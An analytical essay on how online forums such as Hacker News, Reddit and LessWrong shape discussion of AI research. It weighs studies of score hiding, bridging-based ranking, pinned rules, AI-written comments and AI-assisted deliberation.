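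None of the four dimensions covers accuracy. If twenty people think METR's four-hour figure is how long an AI can keep working, and they discuss it politely and patiently, with reasons, their thread does well on all four and is still wrong. A good thread about AI research also has to get the facts right, discuss the document rather than just its title, and include views that a reader wouldn't otherwise meet. Ideally, it would also leave the camps disliking each other a bit less.

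A site's discussion can improve on one measure and get worse on another. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.9 million r/politics posts and comments from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It compared the change that winter with the change over the same months a year earlier. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative, but both groups' comments became less toxic and less hostile.

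The changes were tiny in absolute terms. Political slant moved by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Toxicity, roughly the share of people who would call a comment toxic, fell by 0.002 (about two people in a thousand) from an average of 0.173. The researchers call the shift in slant substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. It would, but mainly because the scores are so close together.

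It is also unclear whether AI-written comments caused the shift. Wang and colleagues measured slant by counting phrases that one party uses more often in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "gas prices", so a change of topic can look like a change of opinion. Their AI detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although three-quarters of the study period was before ChatGPT existed. In their favour, they found no similar shift when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates, including one around the midterm elections.

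The proposed explanation is that AI-assisted replies drift towards the opinion of the comment they answer. This hardens opinion among allies and softens arguments between opponents, but the first effect is larger because people mostly talk to allies. If the same thing happens in discussions of AI, subreddits that are already enthusiastic or fearful about it would become more so, even though their discussions would be very polite.

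### Hiding the score

Early votes attract more votes, so an obvious remedy is to hide scores for a while. Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. This may reduce herding, but it does not address position bias, because Reddit still uses the votes to sort the comments.

Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, compared 34 programming and data science subreddits that hid scores with 34 similar ones that didn't:

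| Average per post | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting any reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor replies | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of code in replies | 0.24 | 0.14 |

(The last three rows cover only posts that got a reply. A "poor" reply is one that moderators deleted or that scored zero or less.)

More people joined in when scores were hidden, and they supplied more links, but also wrote more bad replies and much less code. Tausczik and Cupani think that visible scores discourage some people from commenting and reward others for making an effort. All these effects are small by the usual statistical standards.

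Moderators chose whether to hide scores, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Before matching, subreddits that hid scores had about twice as many moderators as the others. If any of that difference remained after matching, some of the extra "poor" replies may be replies that a stricter team deleted. The study found no increase in words of agreement or disagreement, which the researchers had expected if hidden scores led to fuller debate. The typical subreddit hid scores for only an hour, though, and about half of all comments arrived within an hour of the post.

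Programming forums resemble AI threads more than most of the places researchers study do. In an AI thread, the equivalent of a block of code might be a comment from someone who has worked through a paper's appendix. If hiding scores discourages that person from commenting, a few extra links won't make up for the loss. Muchnik and colleagues also found herding in political threads but not in IT threads, so hiding scores may help more under a story about an AI law than under one about a new model.

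The LessWrong post *lesswrong shows you social signals before the comment* proposes hiding comment scores for an hour, because readers see what other people think of a comment before they read it. One of the site's developers replied that he reads perhaps 10% of what he scrolls past and needs the scores to choose what to read. He also upvotes comments that he thinks others have unfairly voted down, which he couldn't do without seeing their scores.

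In 2013, the writer gwern randomly upvoted or downvoted new LessWrong posts by eight authors and left a stock comment such as "downvoted, not enough math". A month later, the two groups' average scores differed by about ten points after gwern adjusted for one hugely popular post. With such a small sample, the difference could easily have been due to chance, so the test rules out only a very strong effect.

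### Shuffling the comments

Random order also removes the advantage of position. Reddit moderators can switch on "contest mode", which shuffles the top-level comments and hides their scores. There seems to be no published test of whether it improves discussion.

When a long thread shows comments in random order, readers are likely to miss the best ones. If ten of 200 comments are excellent and a reader looks at five, the reader has only about a 23% chance of seeing even one of the ten. Sorting by votes can improve on that even if votes are only a rough guide to quality.

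As a compromise, a user under the LessWrong post suggested showing three random comments at the top without scores and sorting the rest as usual. The developer pointed out that even very popular posts there tend to have only five to ten main comments, so three random ones would nearly eliminate the sorting. On a Hacker News thread with 600 comments, the same idea would barely disrupt the sorting and would give a late, careful comment on an AI paper a chance of being seen.

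### Hacker News's rules

Hacker News relies on written rules and moderators' judgement far more than on experiments. Dang, a moderator there, explained around 2019 that when moderators replace a misleading title, they look for an accurate and neutral phrase in the article itself. They write their own title perhaps once a week at most.

Requiring original titles stops submitters from slanting an AI story, and enforcing the rule takes only moderators' time. But a neutral title can leave out the news. In one case, moderators replaced a title about Reddit's chief executive admitting to altering users' comments, and a user complained that the new one hid what had happened. The rule also doesn't help when the original title is accurate but easy to misread, as with METR's paper. Hacker News could test whether a clearer title helps by showing half its visitors the original and half a version with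 the main condition added, then comparing the comments.

The rule against accusing people of not reading the article has not been tested either. It probably makes threads more pleasant, but whether it makes them more accurate depends on what people write instead. Replying "The article mentions that" settles very little unless the commenter also says where, as the user who cited footnote 36 of "AI 2027" did.

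Y Combinator's *New Hacker News Guideline* banned "gratuitous negativity", meaning negativity that adds nothing of substance. The company had introduced the rule the previous year for posts where people show their own projects, and extended it because it "worked well there". The announcement includes no figures to support this. Years later, johnfn was still complaining of insults under a project he had built with AI, so the rule hasn't eliminated insults, though there might have been more without it.

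dang has a reason for thinking that tone and quality go together. He argues that angry or frightened people become repetitive and uncreative, and that their comments provoke worse ones. When johnfn asked for faster bans, dang replied that moderators were already trying, and that if they knew a more effective way they would be using it.

### Cooling down heated threads

Hacker News also demotes stories whose discussions look like fights. *How ranking works* (2013) gives a formula for the penalty. In the code that the site once published, a story with more comments than points had its ranking score multiplied by

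(points / comments)²

The live site seemed to use a harsher version, perhaps with an exponent of 3. A story with 40 points and 60 comments would then keep 30% of its score. Under the ranking formula from the same period, a three-hour-old story with that penalty would rank as if it were nearly eight hours old.

Counting comments is a crude way to find fights, since people may simply have a lot to say. The thread on "AI 2027" would not have counted as a fight, because its 949 points outnumbered its 621 comments. An obscure, difficult paper about AI risk might count as one if thirty people upvoted it and then had a long technical argument.

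Moderators can correct such mistakes. In 2020, dang wrote that they review the submissions this software penalizes and lift the penalty from any thread that isn't a flamewar. A good thread loses readers while it waits for that review.

In *How Hacker News stays interesting*, Fisher (2019) describes how his article about conspiracy theories in his family, "My parents are Flat-Earthers", spent about an hour at the top of Hacker News before falling to 26th place. A moderator had penalised the story, the software had detected an overheated discussion, and users had flagged it. Fisher came to think that this was a good thing.

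The remaining discussion may well be better, but one author's approval isn't enough to show that it improved. Demotion means fewer people see a bad argument, but it doesn't necessarily improve the argument, and it also hides the article.

### Comments written by AI

Hacker News's guidelines now forbid AI-generated and AI-edited comments because the site is for conversation between humans. In 2025, before the guidelines mentioned this, dang wrote that bots and generated comments had never been allowed, but that he was reluctant to add the rule while the area was changing so quickly and users were handling it well.

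The best argument for the rule is about what a reader can learn by asking questions. In a July 2026 thread, a user called grayclhn, who reviews AI-written documents at work, explained that when such a document has a gap, you can't tell whether its author misunderstood the subject or just didn't proofread the AI's writing. Another user suggested pasting the document into an AI and questioning the AI instead of the author. But grayclhn pointed out that an AI often can't know why the author ignored some obvious alternative.

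Enforcing the rule is much harder. Later in the same thread, grayclhn accused another commenter of using AI, the commenter denied it, and nobody else in the thread could tell who was right. dang acknowledged that enforcement was a separate question and planned to ask users why they flag a post. Suspected AI writing would be one possible answer, though users' suspicions may be wrong.

The rule also has a drawback for discussions of AI research. It bans a decent AI summary of a sixty-page paper but permits a comment from someone who has read only the title, even though the summary could easily be more accurate. The ban may still be the right choice, because without it a thread could fill up with hundreds of summaries that nobody takes responsibility for.

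### Separate votes for quality and agreement

In 2022, after trials on individual threads, LessWrong began letting readers vote separately on whether a comment is a good contribution and whether they agree with it. An ordinary upvote mixes these two judgements. Only the first vote affects the comment's position and its author's karma. The EA Forum soon adopted the same system.

If readers vote separately on quality and agreement, a well-argued case for a late AGI date could score +30 for quality and −12 for agreement. It would stay near the top of the thread, and readers could still see that most voters thought it was wrong. With a single vote for both, it might have ranked lower.

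This seems like a good fit for arguments about AI risk, where the best comment from the other side is often the one most worth reading. But the evidence consists of users' reactions, which were mixed. One user was relieved to separate the two judgements. Another found the pair of numbers so confusing that they wanted to stop commenting. A third worried that people would click "disagree" instead of explaining what was wrong with a comment.

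Several users also doubted that people would vote separately on quality and agreement, since people tend to rate comments they agree with more highly. LessWrong has the data to check how often highly rated comments have negative agreement scores. A convincing test would need to enable agreement voting on only a random subset of threads. It should also ask readers what they think the community believes, because visible agreement scores might increase herding in readers' opinions while reducing it in comment rankings.

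In the thread about AI-written text, a Hacker News user described another alternative, a technology site where readers rate each comment on a five-level scale from −1 (flamebait) to +3 (exceptionally useful), and the site takes the median. If three readers choose +2 and two angry ones choose −1, the comment stays at +2, because the angry readers are a minority. A hostile majority could still drag the rating down.

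### Posting the rules where people can see them

Unlike most rules, those of the subreddit r/science have been tested in a large experiment. For *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*, Matias (2019) worked with the moderators of r/science, which then had about 13 million subscribers. Software pinned the community's rules to the top of randomly chosen discussions.

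Pinning the rules raised the share of newcomers' comments that complied with them by more than eight percentage points and increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average. Matias thinks visible rules change how people behave once they join and also reassure people who would otherwise stay away for fear of harassment.

Pinning the rules can give moderators more work even when a larger share of newcomers' comments comply, because it can also bring in more comments. Suppose newcomers leave 100 comments on a story without pinned rules, and half of the comments comply. If pinning the rules brings in 170 comments and 58% comply, the number that break the rules rises from 50 to about 71. Moderators then have about 21 more comments to remove, even though the thread is better on average.

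This result would probably carry over to a subreddit about AI, since pinning a message takes almost no effort and newcomers there also have to guess what is acceptable. Pinning the rules might also work on Hacker News, which keeps its guidelines on a separate page. But the effect depends on what the rules require. Matias measured whether moderators thought newcomers had followed the rules, and a newcomer can follow every rule while misunderstanding the paper being discussed. And when he pinned a request to fact-check on r/worldnews, discussions got shorter, so a pinned message doesn't always increase participation.

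Deleting comments that break a platform's rules may also improve how people behave afterwards. Behrendt and colleagues describe a study in which automated deletion had this effect, but merely hiding the comments did not. Hacker News hides "dead" comments unless a user changes a setting, which sounds more like the option that didn't work.

### Ranking by agreement across camps

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people approve of even though they usually disagree with each other. Imagine a thread with 80 readers who are worried about AI and 20 who think the worries are hype. They vote on three comments:

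| Comment | Worried readers who upvote | Sceptical readers who upvote | Total upvotes | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anyone who isn't terrified is a fool" | 72 (90%) | 0 (0%) | 72 | 0% |
| "This is just marketing" | 4 (5%) | 18 (90%) | 22 | 5% |
| "The four hours is a person's time, not the AI's" | 52 (65%) | 16 (80%) | 68 | 65% |

Ordinary ranking puts the insult first because the worried readers outnumber the others. A bridging system works differently:

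1. It looks at past votes to see which readers tend to agree with each other.
2. It works out each comment's approval within each group.
3. It scores the comment by something like the lower of the two rates.
4. It ranks the comments by that score.

The factual correction now comes first by a long way, and neither group can win by being larger.

Community Notes, the system that adds readers' corrections to posts on X, uses a subtler version. It doesn't sort people into two groups. Instead, it fits this equation to everybody's ratings:

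predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without data on anyone's politics. If worried readers in the example have a viewpoint of +1 and sceptics −1, and we ignore the first two terms, the insult's ratings of 90% and 0% are 45% plus or minus 45 points, and the correction's are 72.5% plus or minus 7.5 points. The second number in each pair is the size of the note's slant. The first is its helpfulness, the part that slant can't explain, and the system shows a note only if this is high enough.

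Community Notes reduce the spread of the posts they appear on. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44% after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only about 12% and 13%, because much of the spread had happened before the note arrived. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai and colleagues, 2024) found no clear overall reduction in engagement with misinformation from introducing the system, which the researchers attributed to the same delay.

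Speed would matter even more on Hacker News, where a story may be on the front page for only a few hours. Bridging also requires votes from people in both camps who have voting histories. A large aggregator already has those histories, so the main difficulties are engineering and explaining to users why a comment with 68 upvotes ranks above one with 72.

Bridging works much better for comments about facts, such as what METR measured, than for forecasts, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035. People with opposite views of AI risk can agree on the facts but not yet on the forecasts, so a forecast that both camps like may just be vague. If one camp turns out to be right, bridging will have held back its best arguments because the other camp disliked them. AI opinion also has more than two camps. Someone who fears extinction and someone who thinks AI is a bubble might both upvote an attack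 on OpenAI, for opposite reasons, and a simple bridging system could wrongly count that as common ground.

### Moving hostile posts down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of ranking in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in Science. They reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people in a ten-day experiment during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the researchers' software showed some people fewer of these posts and others more.

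Afterwards, people rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by just over two points, and seeing more lowered them by about as much. The effect was similar for both parties. It was small, but the experiment only rearranged what people saw on one site.

This is some of the strongest evidence that ranking can change how camps feel about each other, because the experiment assigned feeds at random and used real posts. It doesn't show that anyone became better informed, or that the effect would last for months. The method also needs a language model to judge every post, and the model will sometimes rank fair criticism lower by mistake.

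The effect may be smaller in threads about AI, because enthusiasts and critics probably dislike each other less than Republicans and Democrats do. On the other hand, the insults that johnfn described are easy to identify, and Hacker News could move them down for everybody at once. A comment such as "these companies are gambling with our lives" is harder to handle, because it is hostile but may also be the commenter's sincere summary of the evidence.

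### Getting help from an AI

An AI can also help people reword messages before they post them. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for online conversations. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested politer or more understanding ways to phrase a message. That person could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

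The assistant's help improved the quality of the conversation and made the other person feel better understood, as Behrendt and colleagues also report. It didn't systematically change anyone's views on guns. That is reassuring if the aim is civility, because the assistant wasn't quietly persuading people, but it also means that politeness alone probably won't bring people's AI timelines closer together.

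These were single conversations between two people who had agreed to talk, whereas a Hacker News comment may have thousands of readers. The site's rule against AI-edited comments would also forbid this kind of help, though it might allow a reminder that flags an insult without rewriting it.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks the one with the broadest support. Members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

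More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. That preference is modest, but the system could serve many groups at once, and human mediators are expensive.

Participants have to write an opinion, read the drafts and reply to them, which few people would do under a headline. The method might be more useful a day later, for turning a 600-comment argument about an AI forecast into a short statement of where the two sides agree and disagree. Someone would still need to check the statement against the forecast, since a group can agree on a mistake.

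### Would it help to narrow the debate?

Moderators who are tired of both "we're all going to die" and "it's all hype" might be tempted to ban the extremes. Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart (2026), in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse*, used a computer model to explore what could happen. It simulates 100 people who post in threads and adjust their opinions to increase this quantity:

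(1 − s) × [(1 − p) × distance from opponents − p × distance from allies] − s × distance from own past opinions

Here s is how much people care about consistency, and p is how much they care about fitting in with allies as opposed to standing apart from opponents. Anyone who speaks outside the site's range of acceptable opinion incurs a penalty. In the worst outcome, "runaway polarization", people split into camps and leave that range altogether.

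The researchers tried four interventions a couple of simulated years in:

| Intervention | Effect on preventing runaway polarization | Effect once it had set in |
|---|---|---|
| Much heavier penalties for breaking existing rules | Highly effective | Reversed 52% of cases |
| Changing the range of acceptable opinion | 23% prevention when widened, 83% more polarization when narrowed | None |
| More attention to neglected topics | Highly effective | None |
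| Amplifying influential moderates | Highly effective | Reversed every case |

("Highly effective" means that it prevented 80–100% of cases.)

Narrowing the range backfired because people could easily stray outside a very narrow range by chance. The result supports enforcing a rule against insults more firmly and counts against banning opinions about doom or hype. However, the heavier penalty in the model was 100 times the original, which is hard to translate into a moderator's action. The study is a simulation, and Klingborg and colleagues acknowledge that several of its settings are hard to estimate from real people.

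The moderates succeed in the model by pulling people towards the middle of the acceptable range, but nothing in the equation makes the middle correct. Compromise may be a reasonable goal in itself on gun control, whereas the chance that AI causes human extinction doesn't depend on the middle position in a Hacker News thread.

Even the successful interventions left "latent extremism". Each simulated person had more than one identity, each with its own opinions, and often became moderate by switching to a milder identity while the extreme one stayed unchanged. A real user could similarly write measured comments about AI on Hacker News and furious ones elsewhere.
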